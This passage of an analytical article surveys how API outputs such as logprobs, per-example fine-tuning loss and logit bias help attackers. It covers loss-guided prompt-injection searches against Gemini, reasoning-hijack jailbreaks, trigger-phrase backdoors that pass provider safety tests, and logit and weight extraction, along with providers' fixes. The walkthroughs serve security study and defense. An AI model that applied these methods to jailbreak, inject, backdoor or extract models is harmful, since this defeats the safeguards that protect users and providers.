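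The team also tried the strings on commercial routers, without using any feedback from them. On Unify, the strings moved between 79% and 91% of the weak model's requests and multiplied the total cost by about 1.7. On NotDiamond, they moved only 15% to 21%. On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings sent every request to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, and the other strings apparently did nothing.

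NotDiamond offers a tool that reports which model it would choose for a request without sending the request to that model. The tool doesn't return a score, but it lets an attacker test strings without paying for answers. Shafran and colleagues used the tool to measure their success rate, not to improve the strings, so their result probably understates what a patient attacker could do.

### The trace as a map of the attack

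An agent's trace can show an attacker how far an attempt got. In a survey of jailbreaks against agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on two small open models with various defenses and found that a safe final answer can hide unsafe planning, memory or tool use earlier in the task. An attacker who sees only the answer would count such an attempt as a failure. The trace can show that the agent accepted the harmful plan and only the last filter stopped it, or that the agent's tool calls had already done the damage.

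Traces can also include the text the agent retrieved. In *Towards Hijacking the Actions of Large Language Model-based Applications*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) show how this text can help an attacker. They attacked code generators, medical assistants and programs that turn questions into database queries. They first asked questions designed to make the application reveal what its database contained about a harmful action. Then they wrote prompts that contained no harmful language but led the application to retrieve that material and build a harmful plan from it.

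The attack produced the intended plan 84.30% of the time on average, and 99.70% in the best case. The researchers didn't test whether other software would carry out the plans. Their attacker could only send text and read the replies, and didn't use action rankings. If the application had shown its retrieved documents in a trace, the attacker could have skipped some of the work of extracting them.

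### Visible reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning may show how it weighed a request against its safety rules. An attacker can use this to write the next attempt. In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, visible reasoning reduced the number of queries an attack needed more than token probabilities did. The reasoning can also provide material for the attack itself.

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *H-CoT*, wrote 50 requests for detailed criminal plans, each supposedly from an instructor who needed the plan for a class. They collected reasoning that the models displayed, altered it and added it to the requests. The models then tended to continue as if the decision to help had already been made. OpenAI's o1 refused about 98% of the requests without the attack but, in some cases, fewer than 2% with it. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from about 20% to 4%. Gemini 2.0 Flash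 Thinking refused fewer than 10% even without the attack, and the attack changed its tone from cautious to eager.

The researchers found another leak in DeepSeek's service. The service displayed a harmful answer as the model wrote it, then covered it with a refusal once a moderation system detected it. Anyone who saved the text before the refusal appeared could keep the answer.

The o1 result is especially relevant to current services because OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary of its reasoning, so the attack evidently didn't need the original text. OpenAI still offers summaries and encrypts the full reasoning. Anyone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read its full reasoning.

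Kuo and colleagues tested models that are now nearly two years old, so their percentages don't apply to current models. Attackers also may not need to see the model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack that puts long, harmless puzzle-solving before a harmful request, and the attacker can write this text without seeing how the target reasons. The attack succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time on four models. Tests on open models suggest that the long passage draws the model's attention away from the harmful words and weakens the internal signals that lead to a refusal.

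## What does a fine-tuning endpoint give away?

Suppose the airline wants its assistant to write more like its staff. It uploads a few hundred past questions with the staff's replies, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them. The airline watches the training loss while the job runs. The copy is learning the style as long as the loss keeps falling, but once the loss levels off, more training is probably a waste of money.

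A malicious customer could misuse this service in two ways. They could train the copy on harmful examples until it stops refusing requests, then use it. Or they could throw the copy away and keep the loss figures, which can show how likely the original model is to produce any text they choose.

Of the fine-tuning risks discussed here, only the reported loss figures leak information about the original model. That information helps an attacker against everyone whose product runs on the model, whereas a copy altered by training on harmful examples is normally available only to the customer who made it. The two risks also need different defenses, because a provider that hid the loss would still be training models on harmful examples.

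### The loss before training changes anything

For a target text of two tokens, a prompt *x* and a model with weights θ, the formula for the loss becomes

L(θ) = −½ [log p(y₁ | x; θ) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ)]

Suppose an attacker plans to plant a passage among the airline's documents so that the assistant replies "Refund approved" after reading it. The prompt *x* contains a passenger's question and the planted passage. For simplicity, we treat each word of the reply as one token.

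| Planted passage | Probability of "Refund" | Probability of "approved" after "Refund" | Probability of the whole reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1% | 2.30 |
| Version 2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4% | 1.61 |

Both versions nearly always fail, but one measurement of each is enough to show that version 2 is better.

Logprobs can't always provide this comparison, because OpenAI returned them only for the most likely tokens. A fine-tuning service has to calculate the loss for any target the customer supplies, however low its probability under the model.

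This loss would be useless to the attacker if it described only the copy, but training has to start by measuring the original. The service runs the unmodified model, with weights θ₀, on the first example and calculates the loss. From that it works out the gradient ∇L, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and it moves the weights a small step the other way:

θ₁ = θ₀ − η · ∇L(θ₀)

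The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Whatever its value, the first loss describes the original model, because the service calculates it before changing anything. The second example's loss comes from the slightly altered weights θ₁, and is approximately

L₂(θ₁) ≈ L₂(θ₀) − η · (∇L₁ · ∇L₂)

If η is close enough to zero, the last term is negligible, so the second loss and all later ones also measure the original model. A customer who chooses a tiny learning rate gets no useful training but can measure the original model's loss on every example they upload.

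In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) based an attack on this idea and tested it on Google's Gemini models. They submitted the same training set to the Gemini API several times, each time with a different, very small learning rate. The reported losses were identical because training at those rates wasn't changing the model enough to affect them.

### Was Gemini's loss a usable score?

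Google didn't document how it calculated the loss, so the researchers had to find out whether it tracked the probability of the target text. The Gemini API returned no logprobs, but Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses, returned an average logprob for each answer. Assuming that both services ran the same models, the researchers took answers with known logprobs and submitted them as fine-tuning examples. The losses fitted a simple pattern:

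reported loss ≈ K(x) − log P(y | x)

The second term is the target's total logprob with its sign reversed. K(x) is an unknown amount that depends on the prompt but not on the target's length. Across ten open-ended questions, losses and logprobs were almost perfectly correlated for long answers, because the second term grows with each token while K(x) stays the same.

K(x) causes more trouble than this result suggests, because an attacker keeps the target fixed and changes the prompt, which changes K(x) with every attempt. The researchers suggest that Gemini's loss may have included the prompt's tokens as well as the target's. If so, replacing a rare token in the prompt with a common one would lower the loss even if it made the target no more likely, and the attacker would mistake this for progress.

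The researchers therefore also tested short targets, where K(x) interferes most. They took three trivia questions, such as one about the breed of the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo, and made ten versions of each by adding a random token. They picked the version with the lowest loss and checked where it ranked by logprob, then repeated this 100 times per question with new tokens. The version with the lowest loss wasn't always the best by logprob, but it was usually among the top few. A search that makes many small choices can work with such a score if its choices are better than random on average.

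### Putting the losses back in order

The Gemini API shuffled the training examples before processing them. A customer who uploaded a thousand prompts got back a thousand losses without knowing which loss belonged to which prompt. Honest customers don't mind, because they care about the overall trend, but an attacker needs to know which prompt scored best.

The researchers included some examples once, some twice and some three times, and confirmed that the service was returning the right losses in a different order from the examples. They then found that the order was the same for every job with the same number of examples, so an attacker who worked it out once could reuse it for other jobs of that size.

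To work out the order in which the service processed their examples, they needed examples whose losses they could rank in advance. They asked the model for a text it could reproduce reliably, then uploaded the correct reply along with increasingly garbled versions of it. In a small demonstration with the phrase "quick brown fox", the correct reply had a loss of 16.1. The loss rose to 41.7 with one corrupted token, 57.5 with two and 75.7 with three. If the service reported these losses in the order 57.5, 16.1, 75.7, 41.7, it must have processed the version with two corrupted tokens first, then the correct reply, then the version with three corrupted tokens, and finally the version with one.

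The method isn't exact, because an extra garbled token doesn't always raise the loss. In large jobs, it put about 7% of the examples in the wrong place, compared with a slower method that is always correct. Labunets and colleagues considered this tolerable because the losses were already noisy.

Their result also shows why a provider shouldn't rely on shuffling, even with a new random order for every job. Shuffling slows an attacker down, but they could still collect the measurements by submitting one example at a time or by identifying examples by how often they repeat.

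### From losses to a prompt injection

The attacker in this study plants text in a web page, an email or a piece of code that someone else's model will read. They start with a handwritten injection, an instruction to ignore the user's request and do something else. The search then adds a string of tokens before and after the instruction without changing it.

Each round of the search uses two fine-tuning jobs. In the first, the attacker tries a few random tokens at every position in the strings to find the position where changes lower the loss most on average. In the second, the attacker tries many tokens at that position and keeps the one with the lowest loss, or changes nothing if none improves on the current string. Like the word-by-word search through the ten blanks, this is a greedy search, which takes the best available step each time without planning ahead.

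After each round, the attacker sends the new text to the ordinary model and checks whether the injection works. At the end they keep the version that worked most often.

The researchers rewrote the benchmark's grading questions so that an answer counted as a success only if it did what the attacker wanted and didn't mention the attacker's instruction. In one example, a comment in a program tells the model to give the wrong output. Gemini sometimes answered correctly and added that a comment was meant to override the result, which would alert the user. The original questions could count such an answer as a success because it contained the attacker's number.

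### How much did the loss help?

The team used 40 injections from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests published by Meta. They compared three versions of each: the original handwritten text, the text after a search guided by the loss, and the text after an identical search that received random numbers instead of losses. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers and repeated each test 20 times.

| Model | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with the loss |
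|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The middle column is the control that the studies of logprob attacks lacked. The attacker there makes as many changes as one who sees the loss, and can still read the model's replies and keep whatever works best. For an attacker who already has black-box access, the loss therefore adds the difference between the last two columns, which is about 21 percentage points on both models, or a little over half of the total improvement.

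The rest of the improvement didn't depend on the leak, and some of it may not have come from the random tokens either. Before running either search, the researchers added a clarifying phrase to 15 of the 40 injections that the original versions lacked. They also reported each injection's best round, which favors both searches over a text tried only once.

Both searches ran for the same number of rounds, but the one with the loss took much longer. The search with random numbers took about 15 minutes per injection. With the loss, it took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash, because the attacker had to wait for the fine-tuning jobs. An attacker without the loss could have used those hours to test many more random strings, but that might not have helped much. On Gemini 1.0 Pro, the success rate of the random search hardly changed from round to round, while the search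 with the loss kept improving.

Results also depended on what the injection asked for. Injections that sent the user to a fake password-reset page worked only about 20% of the time on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 10% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, even after the search. Injections that asked for false claims about what a program does worked 80% of the time on 1.0 Pro and 40% on 1.5 Flash. Every other type worked more than 60% of the time on both models. The researchers suspect that Google had trained the models to resist phishing. A wrong summary of a document is harder to train against because it looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the document says.

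Google had reported much less success with its own automated attacks. In tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash with internal access and 15 million queries, they got the model to disclose sensitive information at most 9% of the time. Labunets and colleagues contrast those queries with their 90 fine-tuning jobs per injection, but the two counts are not directly comparable. Each job scored a large batch of candidates, so their attack used tens of thousands of measurements. Google was also looking for a single string that worked everywhere, which is much harder than tailoring a string to one injection.

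### Did the strings work on other models?

The researchers took the strings they had developed on one Gemini model and tried them on others. They describe the transfer as strong, and the success rates are high, but the random strings often did nearly as well on the other models.

| Developed on | Tested on | Original injection | Random strings | Strings found with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
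| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Another release of 1.0 Pro | 41.0% | 64.5% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 69.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

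Using the loss gave an advantage of 23 percentage points on another release of the same model, as much as on the model that produced the loss. On different models the advantage was between 3.5 and 11 points. Gaps of 5 points or less could be partly chance, because repeated tests varied by about that much. The strings found on Gemini 1.5 Flash kept only a small part of their advantage on other models.

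So the loss seems to help mainly in attacks on the model that produced it. A provider that offers fine-tuning only for its small models would give away less about its large ones than the headline rates suggest. However, the evidence covers only one family of models, and the tests used strings of odd tokens, which also transferred poorly between embedding models. An attack that used the loss to choose between readable texts might transfer better.

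Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the strangest result. The handwritten injections worked on it about as often as on Gemini 1.0 Pro, but surrounding them with almost any string raised the success rate above 80%. The researchers suggest that the newer model was better at following instructions, including an attacker's, but that doesn't explain why the handwritten injections alone did no better than on the older model.

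### What the attack cost

Google charged nothing for fine-tuning through the Gemini API in November 2024, when the researchers did this work. They paid only to test each injection on the ordinary model after every round of the search, which cost about 18 cents per injection on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 2 cents on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The whole study cost them less than $10, while Google bore the much larger cost of running the training jobs.

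Waiting time was the main constraint. Forty injections at 60 hours each would take 100 days if the attacker ran them one after another. Running many at once from a single account slowed the jobs down, but the researchers never hit a limit on the number of jobs, and they point out that an attacker could open several accounts.

An attacker who wanted only one good injection wouldn't need most of this. Sixty hours is a long time to spend on a demonstration, but not on an email that an attacker plans to send to thousands of people whose assistants all run on the same model.

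### Other providers' endpoints

As published, the attack needs a fine-tuning service that accepts a learning rate low enough to leave the model unchanged and reports a separate loss for each example, in an order the attacker can work out. Labunets and colleagues compared four services on these points in April 2025.

| Service | Could a customer make training negligible? | Order of examples | Could a customer ask for one example at a time? |
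|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Yes, until Google's fix in 2025 | Fixed | Yes, until Google's fix |
| Google's Vertex AI | Yes, when last checked | Fixed | No, the service chose the group size |
| OpenAI | Yes, until OpenAI set a higher minimum around January 2025 | The customer could control it | Yes |
| Claude, through Amazon | Much higher minimum than the others | Fixed | No, the service chose the group size |

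These are differences in controls, not attack results. The researchers demonstrated the full attack only on the Gemini API. They were trying it on GPT-4 models when OpenAI raised its minimum learning rate. They hadn't reported anything to OpenAI by then and don't know why the company made the change.

### Google's response

On November 18, 2024, the team told Google about the attack, and Google changed the API in early April 2025. The company set a minimum learning rate high enough that training can no longer leave the model almost unchanged. It also made the service process examples in groups, so each reported loss is for a group instead of a single text.

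The minimum learning rate makes the weights move after the first loss in a job, so later losses describe a model that is drifting away from the original. The first loss still describes the original model, because the learning rate cannot affect it, but grouping makes that measurement less precise.

Labunets and colleagues doubt that restrictions like these are a good general answer, because developers need control over training. Small learning rates often make training more stable, and the best rate depends on the size of the dataset. This objection is fair for a high minimum learning rate but weak for a low one, because the attack used rates at which the model didn't measurably change, and no honest customer pays for training that does nothing. The difficult cases are rates in between, which are low enough to give an attacker several nearly clean measurements and high enough for a cautious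 developer to want.

A provider might also try to spot malicious jobs by scanning the uploaded examples. Such filters mostly look for harmful content, and a prompt injection needn't contain any. An example that pairs a short program with the wrong output looks like an innocent mistake. The researchers say that their jobs looked the same to the provider as ordinary ones. That seems too strong in one respect, since a near-zero learning rate is unusual and a provider can see it without reading the data.

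### When the customer keeps the altered model

An attacker who wants a model without refusals can upload the training data and try the finished model. They don't need to see the loss.

*Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) tests an attacker with exactly this much access. The attacker controls only the dataset and can't observe the training. The provider can filter the data, use a training method designed to preserve refusals, and test the model's safety before releasing it. The researchers disguised harmful examples so that each one looked innocent, and trained the model to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret phrase. Someone testing the model without the phrase would see it refuse as usual.

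On OpenAI's platform, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time against both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The researchers also built their own version of the provider's defenses around three smaller open models. Those models gave harmful answers to at least 92% of a standard set of harmful questions with the phrase, and to about 2% or less without it. Against the same defenses, undisguised harmful data succeeded about 11% of the time or less. The researchers gave each model five tries at a question and counted a single harmful answer as a success, so the rate for individual answers would be lower.

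According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), the company continuously ran automated safety tests on customers' fine-tuned models. A model that misbehaves only when given a secret phrase can pass such tests, because the tester would have to guess the phrase to trigger the behavior.

Filters on the training data can also miss attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), OpenAI's moderation service flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. In one dataset, where 1% of the examples were malicious, it flagged some of the harmless examples and none of the malicious ones. Customers can even weaken refusals without using malicious data. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), fine-tuning on harmless datasets was enough to make GPT-4 much more compliant.

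All of this gives the attacker a capable model that will help with harmful requests, which for many attackers is more useful than a better jailbreak. It doesn't give them new information about the original model. The altered copy is also little use by itself for hijacking the airline's assistant, because the airline is still running the original.

### Who still offers fine-tuning?

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never used the service could no longer start as of May 7, 2026. On July 2, OpenAI also shut out organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

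OpenAI explained the shutdown in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." The quoted explanation is commercial and doesn't mention attacks.

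Existing fine-tuned models will work only as long as the models they are built on. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, along with any fine-tuned versions, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). A customer who fine-tunes one of these models on the last permitted day can use the result for about a week. The shutdown will also end the attack by Li, Wang and Li on OpenAI's own service, at least for the two models they tested.

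OpenAI's models may remain available longer through Microsoft. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February 2026 post on Microsoft's blog, promised existing customers that they could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026 and use the resulting models until March 31, 2027. For the GPT-4.1 models, training continues until Microsoft retires the base model, and customers can use their fine-tuned versions for a year after that.

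Sawers reports that in May 2026 Google was still offering fine-tuning for Gemini, and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude. Google's current preview covers two of its smaller models. Companies can also fine-tune open models on their own computers, but an attacker who has a model's weights can calculate any loss directly and so gains nothing from an endpoint.

How much a fine-tuning endpoint leaks depends on which metrics customers receive, and neither Sawers nor Microsoft's post lists them. In 2024, the Gemini API returned a training loss for every step. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands fine-tuning offering and believes in custom AI models for businesses* reports that OpenAI added metrics calculated over a customer's entire validation set, the examples held back from training. An average over hundreds of examples is enough to show a developer whether training is working, but it reveals little about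 any one text. A loss for every step can reveal much more, depending on how many examples go into each step and how much the model has already changed.

What a fine-tuning endpoint gives away matters more for Google now than it did in 2024, because Google no longer returns logprobs for its Gemini 3.X models. If its fine-tuning service reports a precise loss for individual texts, customers can recover much of that information for the two models they can fine-tune. Google closed this route on the Gemini API in 2025. Labunets and colleagues never ran their attack on Vertex AI, where the comparison suggests that customers could still choose a negligible learning rate but couldn't ask for one example at a time. Anyone with an account can check the current service by submitting a small, harmless job and looking at what it returns.

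## Does hiding or blurring the signals stop attacks?

Google's fix for its fine-tuning service was to keep reporting the loss, but less precisely. A provider can blur any other auxiliary output by rounding it or adding noise. It can also remove the output, return only the largest values, limit how often customers can request it, watch for suspicious series of queries, or restrict it to trusted customers.

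All of these measures make attacks harder for an attacker who relies on the output. They don't stop attackers who don't need that output, such as those who test planted passages on surrogate models or who jailbreak Claude models that return no logprobs.

### Rounding

Suppose the airline's search gives a planted passage a score of 0.8123, and an edit raises it to 0.8131. If the service rounds to two decimal places, the attacker sees 0.81 both times and may throw away a useful edit. The displayed score won't change to 0.82 until the true score passes 0.815, which takes four edits that each add 0.0008.

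If one edit in ten helps and the others do similar harm, an attacker with exact scores finds four helpful edits in about 40 tries. With rounded scores, the attacker must test edits in groups of four, and one random group in 10,000 contains only helpful edits.

An attacker can get around this by making bigger changes, such as rewriting a whole sentence, or by first adding filler words until the score is just below a rounding boundary. At 0.8149, a gain of 0.0002 changes the displayed score from 0.81 to 0.82.

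Rounding probabilities can also hide progress that rounded logprobs would reveal. If rewording a request raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.0001 to 0.001, rounding the probability to two decimal places gives 0.00 both times. Rounding the logprob to one decimal place gives −9.2 and −6.9, which shows the attacker that the rewording helped. A developer who wants to know whether the model is 62% or 97% sure of a category loses almost nothing when probabilities are rounded, so rounding them looks worthwhile. It works less well once a jailbreak template has made "Sure" fairly likely, because further increases then show up even in rounded probabilities.

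### Adding noise

A service could instead add a random error to each score. If it draws a new error for every query, the attacker can repeat the query and average the results. For errors with a standard deviation of σ, telling apart two scores that differ by δ takes roughly this many queries of each version (for a gap of two standard errors):

n ≈ 8σ² / δ²

With σ = 0.01, an attacker would need about 1,250 queries of each version to detect the difference between 0.8123 and 0.8131, but only two of each to detect a difference of 0.02. Noise therefore works best against attackers who make progress in tiny steps. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries needed.

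The service can defeat simple averaging by always adding the same error to the score for a given input. The attacker then has to vary the input, perhaps by adding a space or a comma, to get a new error. These changes may also shift the true score a little, which would make the average less reliable.

### Rebuilding what the service left out

In March 2024, two teams showed that customers could calculate the missing values even when a service returned only the top few, so withholding values may not be safer than blurring them.

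The last step of an LLM computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The logits come from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, which the model multiplies by the weights of its final layer, *W*:

z = W h

Suppose a model has three tokens, a hidden state of one number, and weights of 1, 2 and −1. A hidden state of 3 gives logits of 3, 6 and −3, and a hidden state of 5 gives 5, 10 and −5. Anyone who has seen the first set can work out the second from any one of its logits. Real models have perhaps 100,000 tokens and a few thousand numbers in the hidden state (the hidden size), so a few thousand logits determine all the others.

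To see tokens outside the top five, the teams used logit bias, the control that makes a chosen token more or less likely. If the attacker adds a bias *B* to token *i*, and *y* stands for the returned logprobs, the gap between that token and an unbiased token *R* is

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

For example, suppose the most likely first word is "I", and the attacker adds a bias of 20 to "zebra". The service returns −0.13 for "zebra" and −2.13 for "I". "Zebra" is 2 ahead with the bias, so it is 18 behind without it, which makes it about 66 million times less likely than "I". One query can measure four tokens this way, because "I" takes the fifth place.

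*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) calculates that collecting a full set of probabilities from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would take about 25,000 queries, or 133,000 after allowing for small random differences between OpenAI's responses. But once an attacker has collected enough full sets to learn the pattern in them, each new one takes only about 800 queries. Learning the pattern would cost an estimated $410 to $2,724, depending on the method.

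Finlayson and colleagues also used the pattern to estimate the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attacker can collect outputs until each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the number collected at that point is the hidden size. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs, and this point appeared to lie between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that faulty outputs had inflated the count and that the true size was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two.

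That guess is shaky because another OpenAI model, babbage-002, had a hidden size of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reported this figure in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and OpenAI confirmed it. OpenAI also confirmed the sizes they found for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but asked them not to publish those.

Carlini and colleagues also recovered the weights of the final layer for two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 respectively. The recovered weights match the originals except for a change of coordinates that the attack can't resolve. For the two GPT-3.5 models, they recovered only the hidden size, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

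The final layer is a small part of a model, and the researchers saw no immediate practical use for it. Their method can't reach earlier layers, but it did extract exact internal details of commercial models through two ordinary developer features.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

According to the researchers' web page, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023. They built a working version in November and told the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited how customers could use logit bias and logprobs together. Anthropic never offered logit bias, so the attack never worked on Claude.

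The changes made the attack more expensive but didn't stop it, because an attacker can use logit bias to recover logits even if the service returns no probabilities. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. Carlini and colleagues compared several methods that all use logit bias. In the table, higher precision means a more accurate estimate of each logit.

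| What the service returns | Precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | 23.0 bits | 0.25 |
| Top logprob only | 6.1 bits | 1.0 |
| No logprobs, one token at a time | 7.2 bits | 10.0 |
| No logprobs, best method | 18.0 bits | 3.7 |

Removing logprobs multiplied the number of queries needed by about 15, even with the best method. This is a serious obstacle to an attack that takes millions of queries. A jailbreaker who only wants to follow the logit of "Sure" would need about ten queries per reading instead of one, so a 200-step search would take about 2,000 queries.

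Removing logit bias would have stopped these attacks completely, but developers use it to block unwanted words and control the format of answers. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would still allow some of these uses. They also suggested adding fake dimensions to the final layer, so that an attacker would measure the wrong hidden size.

### Logits from rounding errors

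*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that logit bias can reveal the actual values of logits, which even a full list of exact probabilities does not. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an attacker can use probabilities to learn only the gaps between logits. Chen and Gong recovered the values from the way computers round numbers.

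Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It can store 9.64, but it has to round 10.14 to 10.1. Two tokens, A and B, have logits of either 9.80 and 9.70 or 9.30 and 9.20. The gap is 0.10 in both cases, so both cases give the same probabilities. The attacker adds 0.30 to A and 0.44 to B, and the service picks A in a tie.

| Original logits (A, B) | After adding the biases | After rounding | Token chosen |
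|---|---|---|---|
| 9.80, 9.70 | 10.10, 10.14 | 10.1, 10.1 | A |
| 9.30, 9.20 | 9.60, 9.64 | 9.60, 9.64 | B |

The chosen token reveals which pair of logits the model started with. The same principle applies on real computers, although they round in binary and the gaps between the numbers they can store double at each power of two.

Chen and Gong proved that an attacker can recover the exact logits of two tokens in at most 52 queries. The proof assumes that the service adds biases in standard 32-bit arithmetic, always picks the highest-scoring token, breaks ties consistently and keeps the logits unchanged between queries. The attacker must also know roughly what range the logits fall in.

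The attack's success depended on that last assumption. The researchers tested 11 open models with 64 inputs each, using one range per model that they had chosen with separate inputs. The attack recovered the logits exactly for all 504 inputs that fell within the range. Of the other 200, it gave wrong values for 103 and no answer for 97. A version that searched more than one range worked on all 128 inputs for a small Qwen model under each of three popular programs for running LLMs, using about 118 queries per input on average.

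The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and the researchers ran everything on their own servers. They didn't test a commercial service, where the logits may be less stable. In one of their tests, changing how many requests the server processed together changed the logits slightly.

They also simulated noise by reversing 10% of the service's replies at random. An attacker who trusted each reply recovered the logits in 17 of 2,520 trials, while one who repeated queries until the answer was statistically clear succeeded in 2,502. The noise raised the number of replies needed about fivefold, from 48 to about 243.

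The new leak gives a jailbreaker little extra help, because the gaps between logits already show whether "Sure" is becoming more likely. It is more useful for copying a model's final layer. Providers can easily fix it by subtracting the largest logit from all the logits before adding the biases. In the researchers' tests, this removed the leak and didn't change the chosen token under any of 9,216 random bias settings. A provider could therefore fix the leak and still offer logit bias.

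### Asking the model which attempt is better

Even if a service offers neither logprobs nor logit bias, an attacker can ask the model to give a score in its text response. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) first asked a model how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 100. It nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to guide a search.

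Comparisons worked better. The researchers showed the model two versions of an attack and asked which was more likely to succeed. If the model picked the new version, they kept it, changed a few tokens and asked again. They checked the answers using an open Qwen model whose logits they could read. When the model wrongly preferred a new version, the two versions were nearly equal. Its more common mistake was to reject a slightly better version, which only slows the search.

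They tested jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests, with up to 200 queries for each. The starting prompts came from Andriushchenko and colleagues' templates.

| Target | Before the search | Search with logprobs | Search with comparisons | Average queries, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
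| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Unavailable | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Unavailable | 40% | 79.3 |

The comparisons also worked for prompt injections hidden in documents. On GPT-4o, they raised the success rate from 23.2% to 75.0%, compared to 76.8% with logprobs. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, which returned no logprobs, they raised it from 26.8% to 62.5%.

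These results are strong evidence that attackers can succeed without scores, but weaker evidence that the comparisons were responsible. An attack that succeeds after five queries on average can't have got much information from comparisons, and some of the gain probably came from trying several suffixes. The study has no control in which the search received random answers. In Labunets and colleagues' attack on Gemini, a search given random answers produced a little under half of the improvement.

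For images, by contrast, hiding the logprobs would have made a real difference. The researchers made small changes to photographs so that a model would no longer recognize what was in them, using up to 1,000 queries per image. On five of the six models that returned logprobs, the search that used them did clearly better than the search that used comparisons. It succeeded 87.7% of the time on GPT-4o mini, compared with 50.8% for comparisons, and 93.0% of the time on the smallest Qwen model, compared with 5.3%. When comparing two images, that Qwen model always picked the first, even after the researchers swapped them.

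Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way, because they make better comparisons. This was true within the Qwen family, but Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks much better than Claude Sonnet 3.5. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to compare two texts when they were jailbreaks, which left the attacker with no signal. Training other models to do the same might be a better defense than removing another number from the API.

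### An older warning about hidden scores

Researchers who study smaller models had already seen a defense against membership inference fail because it hid only the scores. In that work, the attacker wanted to find out whether a record was in a classifier's training data rather than in a search database. Classifiers tend to be more confident about records they trained on, so several defenses distorted the confidence scores but didn't change the predicted labels.

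In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the scores with a test of robustness. They slightly altered a record many times and counted how often its label stayed the same. A record that keeps its label through more changes is probably one the classifier trained on.

On a dataset of locations, an attack that read the scores was right 92.6% of the time. A defense called MemGuard cut this to 50%, no better than random guessing. The label-only attack was right 89.2% of the time with or without MemGuard. On the Adult dataset, though, the label-only attack did no better than guessing that every misclassified record was not in the classifier's training data.

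The label-only attack needed 10,000 queries per record in these tests. A more efficient version for images matched the score-based attack with about 2,500 queries, which would have cost about 25 cents. These were small classifiers that had memorized much of their training data, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to LLMs. But hiding scores can fail on LLMs for the same reason, which is that an output the service still returns can depend on the same hidden quantity as the output it removed.

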